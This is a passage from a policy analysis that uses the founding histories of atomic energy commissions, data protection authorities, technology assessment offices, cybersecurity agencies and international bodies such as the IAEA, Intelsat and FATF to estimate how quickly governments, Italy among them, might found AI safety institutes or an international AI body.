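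The Japanese case also shows that governments copy what they believe others have done, even when that belief is mistaken. Yamagishi's *Fake report helped justify need for atomic energy commission* describes how Japan sent 15 people to 14 countries in the winter of 1954–55 to study how they ran atomic energy. Their report said that almost all of these countries used a commission with many members, and it recommended one for Japan. Sumio Hori, an official who had helped compile the report, admitted in a 1988 lecture that only the United States had such a commission. That was slightly too strong, since Canada's board had five members. A junior official had objected at the time to writing the false passage. An overly generous list of AI safety institutes could similarly lead a hesitant government to found one.

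Atomic energy and AI both involved a sudden demonstration of power, rivalry between states and a fear of being left behind. But in 1945 governments owned atomic technology and employed the experts, whereas private companies build frontier AI models and decide which outsiders may test them.

Except for Canada's board, whose main purpose was control, the commissions also existed mostly to develop atomic energy or advise on its development, rather than to ensure its safety. In Britain, a serious reactor fire at Windscale in October 1957 led to an inquiry, and in July 1959 the Authority formed a health and safety branch independent of its operating groups. The United States separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1975, and Japan did so after the Fukushima accident. The *Act for Establishment of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission* (1955, as amended; Japanese Law Translation) now requires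 Japan's older commission to consult the Nuclear Regulation Authority before it decides anything related to safety. A table of bodies founded mainly for nuclear safety would show founding dates decades later for most countries.

### Data protection, the slow case

By 1970 computers had made it practical for governments to combine the records that different offices held on a citizen. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law on 7 October 1970, and its commissioner delivered a first report 18 months later (Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter, *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht*, 1972). A federal law followed on 27 January 1977 (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zum Schutz vor Mißbrauch personenbezogener Daten bei der Datenverarbeitung*, 1977). If Hesse counts as the first founding, every wait in the data protection column is about six years longer.

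Canada and France followed within a year of the German federal law. After a Canadian report recommended protecting personal information in federal databanks, Parliament created a Privacy Commissioner in 1977 through one part of the Canadian Human Rights Act (Parlinfo's *Privacy Commissioners*). The commissioner did not have a dedicated Privacy Act until July 1983.

France created its data protection authority, CNIL, in response to SAFARI, a 1973 project to link government files through a single identity number. DANE de Lyon's *Historique de la protection des données en France* (2017) recounts the public protest that followed in 1974. Parliament created CNIL by law on 6 January 1978. CNIL's *1er rapport annuel* (1980) covers the period from 5 December 1978, eleven months after the law. It also describes study trips to the United States and to Sweden, which had passed the first national data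 protection law in 1973.

France took four years to get from protest to law, partly because it needed a new kind of institution. A data protection authority has to supervise the government, so it could not easily be part of a ministry. The French Senate's law committee proposed a new legal category, the independent administrative authority, according to Sénat's *1977*. An AI safety institute doesn't raise this problem because it doesn't give orders to anyone.

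After 1978 the pace dropped. Britain appointed a Data Protection Registrar with ten staff in 1984, and the office has since become the Information Commissioner's Office, with more than 500 staff, according to the ICO. Italy passed its data protection law on the last day of 1996 and set up its authority in 1997 (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *The Italian Data Protection Authority*). By then it was required to, because a 1995 EU directive obliged every member state to have an independent supervisory authority.

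Japan had a general privacy law from 2003, but each ministry enforced it in its own industries. *The Personal Information Protection Commission as a new subject of information law* (Horibe, 2019) dates the present commission to 1 January 2016. It replaced a narrower commission, set up two years earlier, that supervised the use of a new national identity number. Japan waited 37 years if the earlier commission counts, or 39 if only the present one does. Pressure from abroad probably helped in Japan too, since Japanese companies wanted the EU to accept the country's rules so that personal data could move freely between Japan and the EU.

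Italy's 20-year wait for a data protection authority is a poor guide to when it will found an AI institute, mainly because an outside obligation ended that wait, and no EU law requires a member state to found an institute for testing frontier models. Italy could therefore found an AI institute sooner, if it copies its neighbours, or it could never found one.

The United States has never founded a general data protection authority. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, describes bills that failed in 2022 and 2024 and another that had stalled by September 2026. The recurring dispute is over whether a national standard should override stronger state laws. States continue to pass their own laws, with new ones due to take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, a privacy nonprofit, told Quinlan that the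 chance of a federal law before the end of 2026 was "vanishingly small". He listed catastrophic AI risk among the subjects competing for Congress's time.

Passing the 2022 or 2024 bill might not have added an entry to the table, because both would have left federal enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission, an existing consumer protection agency. A country can go half a century without founding a new body because an older one does part of the work. Leaving out the United States, a censored case, would raise the founding rate for data protection from 0.04 to 0.07.

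Like AI, computerised records spread through every industry and across borders, and a few governments acted early while others watched. But data protection authorities enforce rights against companies and the state, so setting one up takes a statute and often years of argument. Their history is a better guide to how quickly countries set up AI regulators than to how quickly they set up testing institutes.

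### The Office of Technology Assessment

Parliamentary technology assessment offices are the closest in function to AI safety institutes, because they employ experts to study new technologies and have no power to regulate. The US Congress created the first, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in October 1972, and it started work in 1974. Committees of either house could ask it to study a technology's likely harms, costs, benefits and uses. It published about 750 reports before it closed.

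In 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Republicans had just won both houses on a promise to shrink government, and wanted to start with Congress's own budget. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) calls the closure "a fit of muscle flexing". That is a little unfair to OTA's critics, who had reason to complain that its studies could take longer than the debates they were meant to inform, and that other congressional offices did related work. Still, the closure saved only about $22 million a year, and few voters would miss an office that advises legislators.

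Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but never repealed the law that founded it, so OTA still has a legal basis 31 years after its last employee left. Supporters have repeatedly tried to restore its funding. *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (Behrens, 2019) reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for this in May 2019. The money was later dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

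At the same time, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, was enlarging its own technology assessment team. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center discusses both a larger GAO unit and a new OTA. The two plans are compatible in principle, but each expansion at GAO makes a separate office seem less urgent. Relying on GAO also exposes technology assessment to cuts in GAO's budget, and in June 2025 the same House committee approved a 49 per cent cut. *OTA*, from the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which campaigns for the office's return, used that vote to argue for restoring the office. An article republished by the Center (2026) quotes Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, who gives the spread of AI as one of his reasons for wanting the office back.

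OTA was closed even though it had a statute and a bipartisan board drawn from both houses of Congress. The proposals to give US CAISI, the American AI institute, a statute would make it harder for a president to close but would not guarantee its annual funding.

US CAISI has some protection that OTA lacked. It serves the executive branch, which has its own reasons to learn what models can do in a cyberattack, and leading companies have signed agreements to work with it.

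France created a parliamentary office in 1983, Britain in 1989 and Germany in 1990, and all three still have one, even though the American office closed. Italy's lower house set up a committee for the same purpose around 1997. It is doubtful whether this counts as a founding, and excluding it lowers the founding rate from 0.02 to 0.01. Canada and Japan never created an equivalent, and their legislators use the research staff of their parliamentary libraries.

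### Cybersecurity agencies

All seven countries have founded a national cybersecurity agency, over a span of three decades. Germany opened the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) on 1 January 1991, building on the cipher office of its foreign intelligence service. Japan set up a centre in its Cabinet Secretariat in 2005, and France created ANSSI by decree in 2009. Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre inside the signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, in 2016, and Canada copied that arrangement in 2018. A month later the US Congress turned a directorate of the Department of Homeland Security into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Italy founded its National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) in 2021.

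The 26-year wait for the fourth country is due more to the start date than to slow governments. The count starts in 1991 with the German agency, an early outlier founded when few ministers worried about cyberattacks. Four of the seven foundings fell between 2016 and 2021, after attacks had become frequent and expensive. AI had no such gap between the first institute and general political interest, because Britain opened that institute at a summit attended by the other six countries.

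Most of these agencies also had predecessors that did similar work, so several would not count as new organisations on a strict test. The AI safety institutes resemble them in this respect too. ANSSI in France and the BSI in Germany each supply part of their country's AI institute.

Cybersecurity agencies differ from AI testing bodies in a way that may matter for Italy. A cybersecurity agency defends its own country's networks and has to respond when they are attacked, so no government can rely on a neighbour's. Test results for an AI model are much easier to share. If Britain or Germany finds that a model can write dangerous malware, the finding also applies in Italy. A country therefore has less need for its own testers, at least as long as others share their results.

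Italy is the only G7 country without an AI institute, so the most relevant number for it is the gap between the sixth and seventh foundings in earlier fields. In atomic energy, the gap was 25 days. In cybersecurity, it was about two and a half years, and Italy was the seventh country. In data protection, the United States still has no national body almost 11 years after the sixth country founded one. Fewer than six countries have founded a body for parliamentary technology assessment. Italy eventually founded a body in all four fields, if its parliamentary committee counts, but it was never among the first three. This suggests that Italy is more likely to found an AI institute late than never, though four cases are weak evidence.

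### Recombinant DNA: fast committees and no agency

In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. That October, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, set up an advisory committee. Scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safeguards. In June 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that required stricter laboratory precautions for experiments judged more dangerous.

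Britain set up its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group in 1976. By the end of the decade, France, Germany, Canada and Japan also had committees or official guidelines. Six countries had responded in about five years. This was faster than in any column of the table and is the closest match to the spread of AI safety institutes.

None of them needed a new agency to do it. In the United States, the NIH already paid for much of the research and could make its grants conditional on following the guidelines. The guidelines did not bind companies, but companies mostly complied. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have made the guidelines binding on everyone, but passed none. As researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen, the NIH relaxed its guidelines and interest in legislation faded.

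With both recombinant DNA and AI, researchers warned of risks before any disaster, and governments turned first to experts and voluntary rules. But governments do not fund the leading AI developers, so they cannot enforce guidelines by threatening to withhold grants. The DNA committees could judge an experiment from a written proposal, whereas AI testers need the model itself, because even its developers often don't know what it can do until someone tries.

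The American government founded no new agency for recombinant DNA, but it had rules in place within two years of the scientists' letter. A historian who judged the speed of its response only by new agencies would miss these rules and might conclude that the government had done nothing.

### Nanotechnology: work for existing regulators

President Clinton announced a large American research programme on nanotechnology in January 2000, and the other G7 countries soon had their own. The technology uses structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Familiar substances can behave differently at that size, and some scientists worried about how the particles would affect the lungs or the environment.

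In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that existing regulators close the gaps in the rules on nanotechnology. Governments largely did this. In the US, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handled nanomaterials under its chemicals law, and the Food and Drug Administration handled them product by product. The EU amended its rules on cosmetics and chemicals. France introduced a compulsory register of nanomaterials in 2013 and gave it to an existing health and safety agency. In 2009 J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official, proposed a new US agency whose remit would have included nanotechnology, but no administration took up the idea.

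When the EPA asked companies in 2008 to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made, only about 30 took part in the basic programme. AI companies have been more willing to submit models for testing, perhaps because there are few leading developers and each is under close public scrutiny.

Nanotechnology, like AI, is a broad label for something used in many products, but almost all of those products already had a regulator. A sunscreen with nanoparticles, for example, is still a cosmetic. It is not obvious who should be responsible for a frontier model that can help with a cyberattack, tutor a child and write legal advice. This is the best argument for a dedicated institute, though governments that see AI mainly as a component of other products will find it weaker.

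### Technologies without an agency

The table includes these four columns because governments founded the bodies listed in them. A search for precedents that looks for agencies will find atomic energy but miss nanotechnology, so the resulting founding rate will be too high.

The calculation also overstates the rate, because the clock starts at the first founding and a technology for which nobody founded an agency therefore contributes no waiting time. Across the four columns, the six followers founded 21 bodies in about 478 years of combined waiting, a rate of 0.044 per year. Including nanotechnology, for which seven countries have each gone about 27 years without founding an agency, adds 189 years and lowers the rate to 0.031. With three such technologies, the rate would be 0.020, less than half the original figure. The number of such technologies is unknown because governments rarely record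 decisions not to found an agency.

The comparison also needs to use the same definition of a body for AI and for earlier technologies. In 2004 the US National Cancer Institute opened a laboratory that tests nanomaterials intended for use against cancer. Much like several AI safety institutes, the laboratory is part of an older agency, has a technical task and has no regulatory power. Counting such units for AI but not for nanotechnology would make AI look more exceptional than it is.

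This bias matters less for Italy than for a new international AI safety organisation. Italy is deciding whether to follow six countries that have already founded AI institutes, so it is reasonable to measure time from the first founding and ignore technologies for which no country founded a national body. The international organisation does not exist yet, so a fair comparison includes every technology for which governments could have created an international body and did not. A list of successful precedents omits all of these.

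## Case histories: international bodies founded for earlier technologies or by the G7

The quickest of the six bodies below met two months after governments proposed it, and the slowest took almost six years. The slowest had no treaty, so informal bodies are not always set up quickly.

| Body | Legal form | Trigger | Proposal | First meeting | Months | G7 countries at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
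| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Treaty | Nuclear arms race | December 1953 | October 1957 | 46 | All seven |
| Intelsat | Interim agreements, later a treaty | Space race | May 1961 | August 1964 (signing) | 39 | All seven |
| International Energy Agency (IEA) | Treaty applied before ratification, inside the OECD | Oil embargo | December 1973 | November 1974 | 11 | All but France |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Informal | Spread of missile technology | November 1982 | September 1988 | 70 | All seven |
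| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Informal | Drug money in banks | July 1989 | September 1989 | 2 | All seven |
| Financial Stability Forum | Informal | Asian and Russian financial crises | October 1998 | April 1999 | 6 | All seven |

The start dates are not strictly comparable, because the missile regime's count starts with a secret American directive and FATF's with a public announcement by leaders whose staff had already prepared it. The missile regime first met 17 months after its own public announcement.

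### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan for atomic energy to a new UN commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, and license and inspect the rest. It could also punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment.

The Soviet Union replied within days that states should first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then discuss controls. The Americans did not want to give up their bombs before inspections worked, and Stalin did not want inspectors while only the Americans had bombs. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, adds that many other governments would also have refused to hand over so much power, and that some Americans, including Robert Oppenheimer, thought the plan unrealistic. Six weeks after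 Baruch's speech, the US Congress made the plan even less credible by forbidding the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy.

In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed inspections of national nuclear programmes, similar to those most countries accepted 20 years later. The United States and its allies thought the proposed inspections were too weak. The UN Atomic Energy Commission held about 200 sessions without reaching an agreement.

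Three countries had national atomic energy bodies within 14 months of Hiroshima. An international body took 12 years and, unlike the national ones, needed rival governments to agree.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

President Eisenhower wanted his proposal to avoid the fate of the Baruch Plan, so he designed it not to depend on a complete system of inspection. Governments would give nuclear material to an agency, which would pass it on for peaceful use. As the agency's "bank" grew, less material would be available for weapons.

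| Date | Step | Months since the speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 December 1953 | Eisenhower proposes the agency at the UN | 0 |
| March 1954 | Washington sends Moscow an outline, but Moscow wants a ban on nuclear weapons first | 3 |
| December 1954 | The UN General Assembly endorses the idea | 12 |
| Early 1955 | Eight countries begin drafting without the Soviet Union | About 14 |
| July 1955 | The Soviet Union agrees to join the talks | 19 |
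| February to April 1956 | Twelve countries revise the draft | 27 to 28 |
| October 1956 | A conference of 82 states approves the statute | 34 |
| 29 July 1957 | The statute enters into force | 44 |
| 1 October 1957 | The first General Conference opens in Vienna | 46 |

Historians disagree about whether the IAEA was founded quickly. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* calls four years "an incredible feat" for a world split into two blocs. Goldschmidt (1977), in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, counts from the failed efforts of 1946 to 1948 and gets more than ten years. Both figures are relevant to estimating how long a treaty organisation takes to found, because the shorter one covers only the attempt that worked.

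The agreement was possible mainly because it required so little of its members. According to Fischer, who took part in the negotiations, a member's only legal duty was to pay its share of the running costs. A country had to accept inspections only if it received help through the agency or had agreed to them in some other way. Limiting inspections also avoided a technical problem, since American officials doubted that inspections could work at all. One task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. The officials went ahead because they expected other countries to export reactors anyway, with fewer conditions.

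The United States also told the Soviet Union in May 1954 that it would found the agency with or without Soviet participation, so Moscow could not stop it by staying away. After Stalin's death, Soviet leaders were more willing to negotiate. Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, thought the most significant feature of the talks was that they succeeded.

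Small groups did nearly all the drafting. When 82 states met in New York, delegates had only eight working days to propose amendments, each of which needed a two-thirds majority. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) records that the final text was close to the draft by the group of twelve and that 70 states signed it on the first day. Most signatories also expected to benefit. A 1955 UN conference in Geneva had convinced many governments that nuclear power would soon make them rich, and developing countries hoped the agency would help them get it.

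The resulting agency could not do its main job. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg, but the planned uranium bank was never created. Fischer writes that by 1958 politics had made it impracticable for the agency to begin some of its main tasks. Its inspections became important only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the two superpowers began to work together against the spread of nuclear weapons.

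Thailand proposed a clause in the IAEA's statute that let any state ask the agency to inspect that state's own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they expected no government to want inspectors, but the clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The agency had 59 members at the end of its first conference and 168 by 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017).

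### Intelsat

Intelsat owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. President Kennedy committed the United States to such a system in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space. Congress passed a law in August 1962 that created a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat, and the first satellite went up in April 1965.

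Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons why Intelsat was founded so quickly. The US government was in a hurry, partly because the telephone company AT&T might otherwise have built a system that served only rich countries. It also kept the group small, deciding within a month of the 1962 law to leave out the UN and developing countries. Finally, the agreements were temporary, so governments could postpone questions they disagreed on.

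The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules kept its share above half. Important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent, so the United States needed some European support. If 60 days passed without agreement, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 per cent, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. Europe accepted these terms in exchange for a promise to renegotiate.

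Talks on the permanent treaty began in February 1969, and it took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took the management away from COMSAT. The interim agreements had taken two years from the start of the international effort, and the permanent treaty took four, although it involved the same technology and many of the same governments. This comparison is close to a controlled test of interim agreements, but Intelsat had gained many members by 1969 and the Europeans had more bargaining power.

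Forethought, a research organisation, proposes Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Through Intelsat, the United States shared control of a valuable technology it could have developed alone. But Forethought lists important differences. Governments paid for much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies lead in AI. AI also matters more to the military, and America's allies now supply essential parts of the chip industry, so they could hold out for better terms and slow the talks.

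Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress, includes a draft treaty that would again be interim. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Five of these are G7 members, so the project would pass the threshold of three. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes.

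The proposal borrows Intelsat's voting rules but is closer to the Baruch Plan in ambition. Members would have to stop training the most advanced models outside the project, so their leading companies would have to give up that work unless the project hired them. It's doubtful whether an organisation that builds AGI counts as one focused on AI safety, even if safety is the reason for building it jointly.

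### The International Energy Agency

Arab oil producers cut supplies to several Western countries in October 1973. On 12 December the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, proposed that the oil-importing countries act together. Thirteen of them met in Washington in February 1974, and most of them went on to draft an agreement. Sixteen countries signed it on 18 November, and the board of the new International Energy Agency met for the first time the same day.

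The treaty obliged its members to hold emergency stocks of oil, cut demand in a crisis and share supplies if one of them ran short. Parliaments would normally have had to ratify such a treaty before it took effect, but the signatories applied it provisionally from the first day. It formally entered into force in January 1976, more than a year after the agency had started work. The OECD had set up the agency by a decision of its council three days before the signing, and provided its legal home and headquarters.

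France refused to join the International Energy Agency until 1992, because it wanted to deal with the oil producers separately and distrusted American leadership. The other six G7 countries went ahead without it, which suggests that an AI body might not need unanimous support either. But France was a large oil importer like the others, and an AI body without the United States would be more like an oil-sharing scheme without the country that had most of the oil.

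The agency's powers grew slowly. Its members first released emergency stocks together in January 1991, at the start of the Gulf War. The agency has since become a major source of forecasts on all kinds of energy.

### Three bodies the G7 founded without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering. G7 leaders created it in a short passage of their 56-paragraph declaration, *Paris Economic Summit* (1989). They asked it to review existing efforts, consider further ones and report by April 1990, and left it to France to call the first meeting. *G-7 Financial Action Task Force Prepares for Recommendations* (Zagaris, 1989) dates that meeting to 18 September, two months after the summit.

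The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began as a nine-month study group but never disbanded. Such a short mandate is easy to agree to, because a government that dislikes the group can expect it to end soon. FATF's anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), describes how the group issued 40 recommendations in 1990 and began to monitor whether its members followed them in 1991. It took on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. Its staff grew from three to 50 and its membership from 16 to 38, but ministers did not give it a permanent mandate until April 2019. It now publicly names countries with serious weaknesses in their controls, which can make it harder for their banks to do business abroad.

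The Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of common rules on exporting missiles and their parts, took much longer to found and has grown much less. President Reagan ordered work on the spread of missile technology in November 1982, and American officials then negotiated quietly with the other six G7 governments. The seven announced the rules in April 1987 and met as a regime in September 1988. They were worried about a gradual increase in the number of countries that could build rockets, rather than reacting to a single event. Each also had companies that wanted to go on selling space technology. The regime now has 35 members and covers missiles for chemical and biological weapons too, but it has no secretariat.

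The Financial Stability Forum is the model for Canada's proposed technology stability board. In October 1998, after financial crises in Asia and Russia, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors asked Hans Tietmeyer, the head of the German central bank, how supervisors could cooperate better. He reported in February 1999, the ministers accepted his proposal nine days later, and the forum met in April. It had a tiny secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which already served the world's central banks.

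The Financial Stability Forum did not prevent the much larger crisis of 2008. In April 2009 the G20 leaders renamed it the Financial Stability Board, added the G20 countries that were not yet members and gave it a stronger mandate. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired the board from 2011 to 2018. A count of new organisations should probably include the forum in 1999 but not the board in 2009, because the board took over the forum's work and secretariat.

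### G7 initiatives that faded

In July 2000 the leaders of the G7 and Russia, meeting in Okinawa, Japan, set up the Digital Opportunity Task Force to help poorer countries benefit from the internet. Like FATF, it began with a single report to write. It first met within about four months and presented a plan in 2001, and the leaders wound it up in 2002. Finance ministries had a continuing reason to meet about money laundering, but no ministry needed the digital task force, which dealt with something that aid agencies and companies were already working on.

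At their 1982 summit in Versailles, the G7 leaders created a working group on technology, growth and employment, which proposed 18 joint projects on subjects from robotics to fish farming. The leaders lost interest within a few years and most of the projects are forgotten, but the Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards still exists. Its laboratories test the same material separately and compare their results to develop reliable methods for measuring new materials. The International Network of AI institutes does much the same with AI models, and the Versailles project's survival suggests that this kind of technical cooperation can outlast politicians' attention.

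The G7 can also be slow when there is no treaty to negotiate. In June 1987 the leaders decided to set up an international committee on the ethics of AIDS. According to the 1989 declaration, it met 23 months later, in May 1989, during the epidemic.

These examples are easy to find because the leaders gave each group a name. Summit declarations also contain many vaguer promises that led to nothing.

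### Do crises speed up founding?

The cases only partly support the claim, common among people who expect a new AI organisation, that it will take a disaster to create one. A crisis isn't necessary for speed, though the slowest of the informal bodies all lacked one. The International Energy Agency and the Financial Stability Forum followed sudden crises and took 11 and six months respectively. FATF, the digital task force and the International Network all met within six months without a crisis. The AIDS committee, the Global Partnership on AI and the missile regime also had no sudden crisis, and they took 23, 30 and 70 months.

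With so few cases, even this pattern depends on whether one or two debatable events count as crises. Eisenhower spoke four months after the Soviet Union tested what the Americans took for a hydrogen bomb, and Kennedy announced the satellite system just after a Soviet success in space. If both events count, the four bodies with a crisis took a median of 25 months and the six without one about 15, which would suggest that crises slow the founding of such bodies.

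The comparison also leaves out crises that produced no international agreement for years. Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan and years of deadlock. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but governments still took four and a half years to agree on a pandemic treaty, from the first proposal in November 2020 to the adopted text in May 2025.

Crises seem to be more reliable at getting leaders to adopt plans that already exist. In autumn 1960, a staff report for Lyndon Johnson recommended a global satellite system, months before Kennedy needed a quick success in space. Forethought similarly argues for drafting an AI treaty now because political opinion could change suddenly. Canada's stability board and the institution in the September Call are also plans that ministers could announce after an accident.

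Governments also respond to crises by giving existing bodies more to do. Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance in normal times but let it do more after crises such as the Chernobyl accident and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. After Chernobyl, in April 1986, governments also used the IAEA to negotiate a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents. They adopted it that September, and it entered into force in October. Crises also led FATF to take on work on terrorism and the Financial Stability Forum to become the Financial Stability Board.

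That treaty, which took six months, closely resembles the incident-reporting rules that several governments now want for AI. It did not create an organisation. A serious AI accident before 2029 might likewise lead governments to give the International Network a bigger budget and a duty to pass on warnings. This could improve safety more than a new body would, but it would not count as a new organisation.

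### How much the legal form matters

The seven informal bodies, including the faded initiatives and the two AI bodies, took a median of six months from proposal to first meeting. The three based on treaties or interim agreements took 11, 39 and 46 months. The legal form doesn't account for all of this difference. Governments choose a treaty when they want a body to own satellites, handle uranium or share out oil, and they would argue about such things for a long time even without a treaty.

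States took 34 months to agree on the IAEA's statute, nine months to ratify it and two more to prepare the first conference. An informal body with the same tasks would have avoided the nine months of ratification, but perhaps little other delay. Ratification can take much longer. The treaty founding the International Criminal Court needed 60 ratifications, compared with 18 for the IAEA's statute, and took four years to get them.

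Governments have found ways to start international bodies before the legal work is complete. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and the International Energy Agency applied its treaty provisionally. Placing a new body inside an existing organisation also saves time. The OECD hosted the energy agency and FATF, and an international bank hosted the Financial Stability Forum. By contrast, four cities competed to host the IAEA, and the staff of its preparatory commission worked seven days a week to draft its budget, rules and agreements.

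These differences determine whether a body proposed in September 2026, as Canada's was, could exist before 2029. It would first meet in March 2027 at the pace of the Financial Stability Forum, in August 2027 at the pace of the International Energy Agency, and in July 2030 at the pace of the IAEA. An Intelsat-style interim agreement could come just before or just after the start of 2029, since two years of talks beginning in January 2027 would end in January 2029. These dates assume that the proposal succeeds.

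The United States was also a founding member of all six bodies in the first table and proposed four of them, so they provide little evidence of how fast other governments could act without it. The International Criminal Court is a better guide, although it has nothing to do with technology. Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Britain were all members when it opened in July 2002, and the United States has never joined. The court has had great difficulty bringing to trial people whom powerful non-members protect.

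## Statistical studies of how public bodies are founded, spread and close

The case histories cover a few dozen bodies, most well known because they lasted. Political scientists have compiled datasets of hundreds of agencies and international organisations, many now forgotten. These data show that governments copy one another's regulators and that American agencies close far more often than their reputation suggests. Governments have also turned from treaty organisations to informal bodies, which the standard dataset on international organisations leaves out.

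### Event-history analysis

Most of these studies use event-history analysis, a set of methods for estimating how long something takes to happen and what makes it happen sooner. The founding rate of 0.1 per year for the six towns' public pools was a simple example. Splitting that decade into shorter periods shows how the rate changed.

| Period | Towns without a pool | Towns that already have one | Years of waiting | Openings | Rate per year |
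| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years 1–2 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Years 3–4 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Years 5–6 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Years 7–8 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Years 9–10 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The towns without a pool are "at risk", which here means only that they could still build one. The event is opening a pool, and a town drops out of the count once it opens one. The two censored towns add waiting time to every row.

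The rate doubles over the first eight years as more towns have pools, as it would if towns imitated each other. Then it falls to zero, perhaps because the last two towns never wanted a pool. Four openings are too few to confirm either explanation. The number of pools also rises with time, so the rate may have doubled because the towns were getting richer. Researchers try to separate these explanations by following many countries and several kinds of body at once, because on any date some countries will have many neighbours with a given kind of body and others will have few.

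The most common model, the Cox proportional hazards model, multiplies a baseline by the effects of other factors:

h(t) = h<sub>0</sub>(t) × e<sup>b₁x₁ + b₂x₂</sup>

The baseline h<sub>0</sub>(t) can take any shape over time. In a study of foundings, x₁ could be the number of neighbours that already have the body, and x₂ could be 1 after a change of government and 0 otherwise. The researcher estimates b₁ and b₂ from the data. If b₁ is 0.2, each additional neighbour with the body multiplies the founding rate by e<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.22. Studies of closures use the same equation, but the units at risk are existing bodies and the event is closure.

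These models usually assume that every censored case will have the event eventually. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that some government agencies may never close. He re-ran his model as if the surviving agencies had lasted another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated effects became smaller but remained statistically significant. Applied to the founding of AI institutes, the same assumption would mean that Italy will eventually found one, which is just as questionable.

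### Imitation as a cause of founding

*The global diffusion of regulatory agencies* (Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín, 2011) is the largest study of how agencies spread. It covers the founding of autonomous regulators in 48 countries and 15 economic sectors between 1966 and 2007, which gives 720 combinations of country and sector in which a government could have founded one. A 2009 working paper with the same title covers 16 sectors and goes back to the 1920s.

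A government that founds a telecoms regulator may be copying telecoms regulators abroad or repeating what it has already done at home in another sector, such as electricity. Studies that follow several sectors at once can distinguish between the two. Jordana and colleagues treat both other countries and other sectors as possible sources of copying, and allow their influence to differ between the early and late stages of the spread.

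*The Diffusion of Regulatory Capitalism in Latin America* (Jordana and Levi-Faur, 2005) found both kinds of copying. A country was more likely to create a regulator the more regulators it already had, and the more other countries had one in the same sector. Both patterns suggest that Italy will found an AI institute, since six G7 countries have one and Italy already has separate agencies for cybersecurity, data protection and digital government. But a country with many agencies also has more options for giving a new task to an existing one, which an event-history study of new agencies would not count as a founding.

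A country's decision to found a public body seems to be influenced more by its neighbours than by distant countries. *The emergence of regulatory regionalism*, by Fernández Marín and Jordana, describes regulatory agencies as spreading very successfully within world regions. The German institute of 2026 may therefore influence Italy more than the South Korean or Australian ones, especially as Germany is also in the EU.

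In a study of European regulators, Gilardi (2005) concluded that governments influenced one another's decisions, and that the symbolic value of an independent regulator mattered more than the work it did. Having one showed that a government was modern and could be trusted. If AI institutes spread for similar reasons, their number will grow faster than the amount of testing, because a government that mainly wants to be seen to have an institute can stop once it has announced one.

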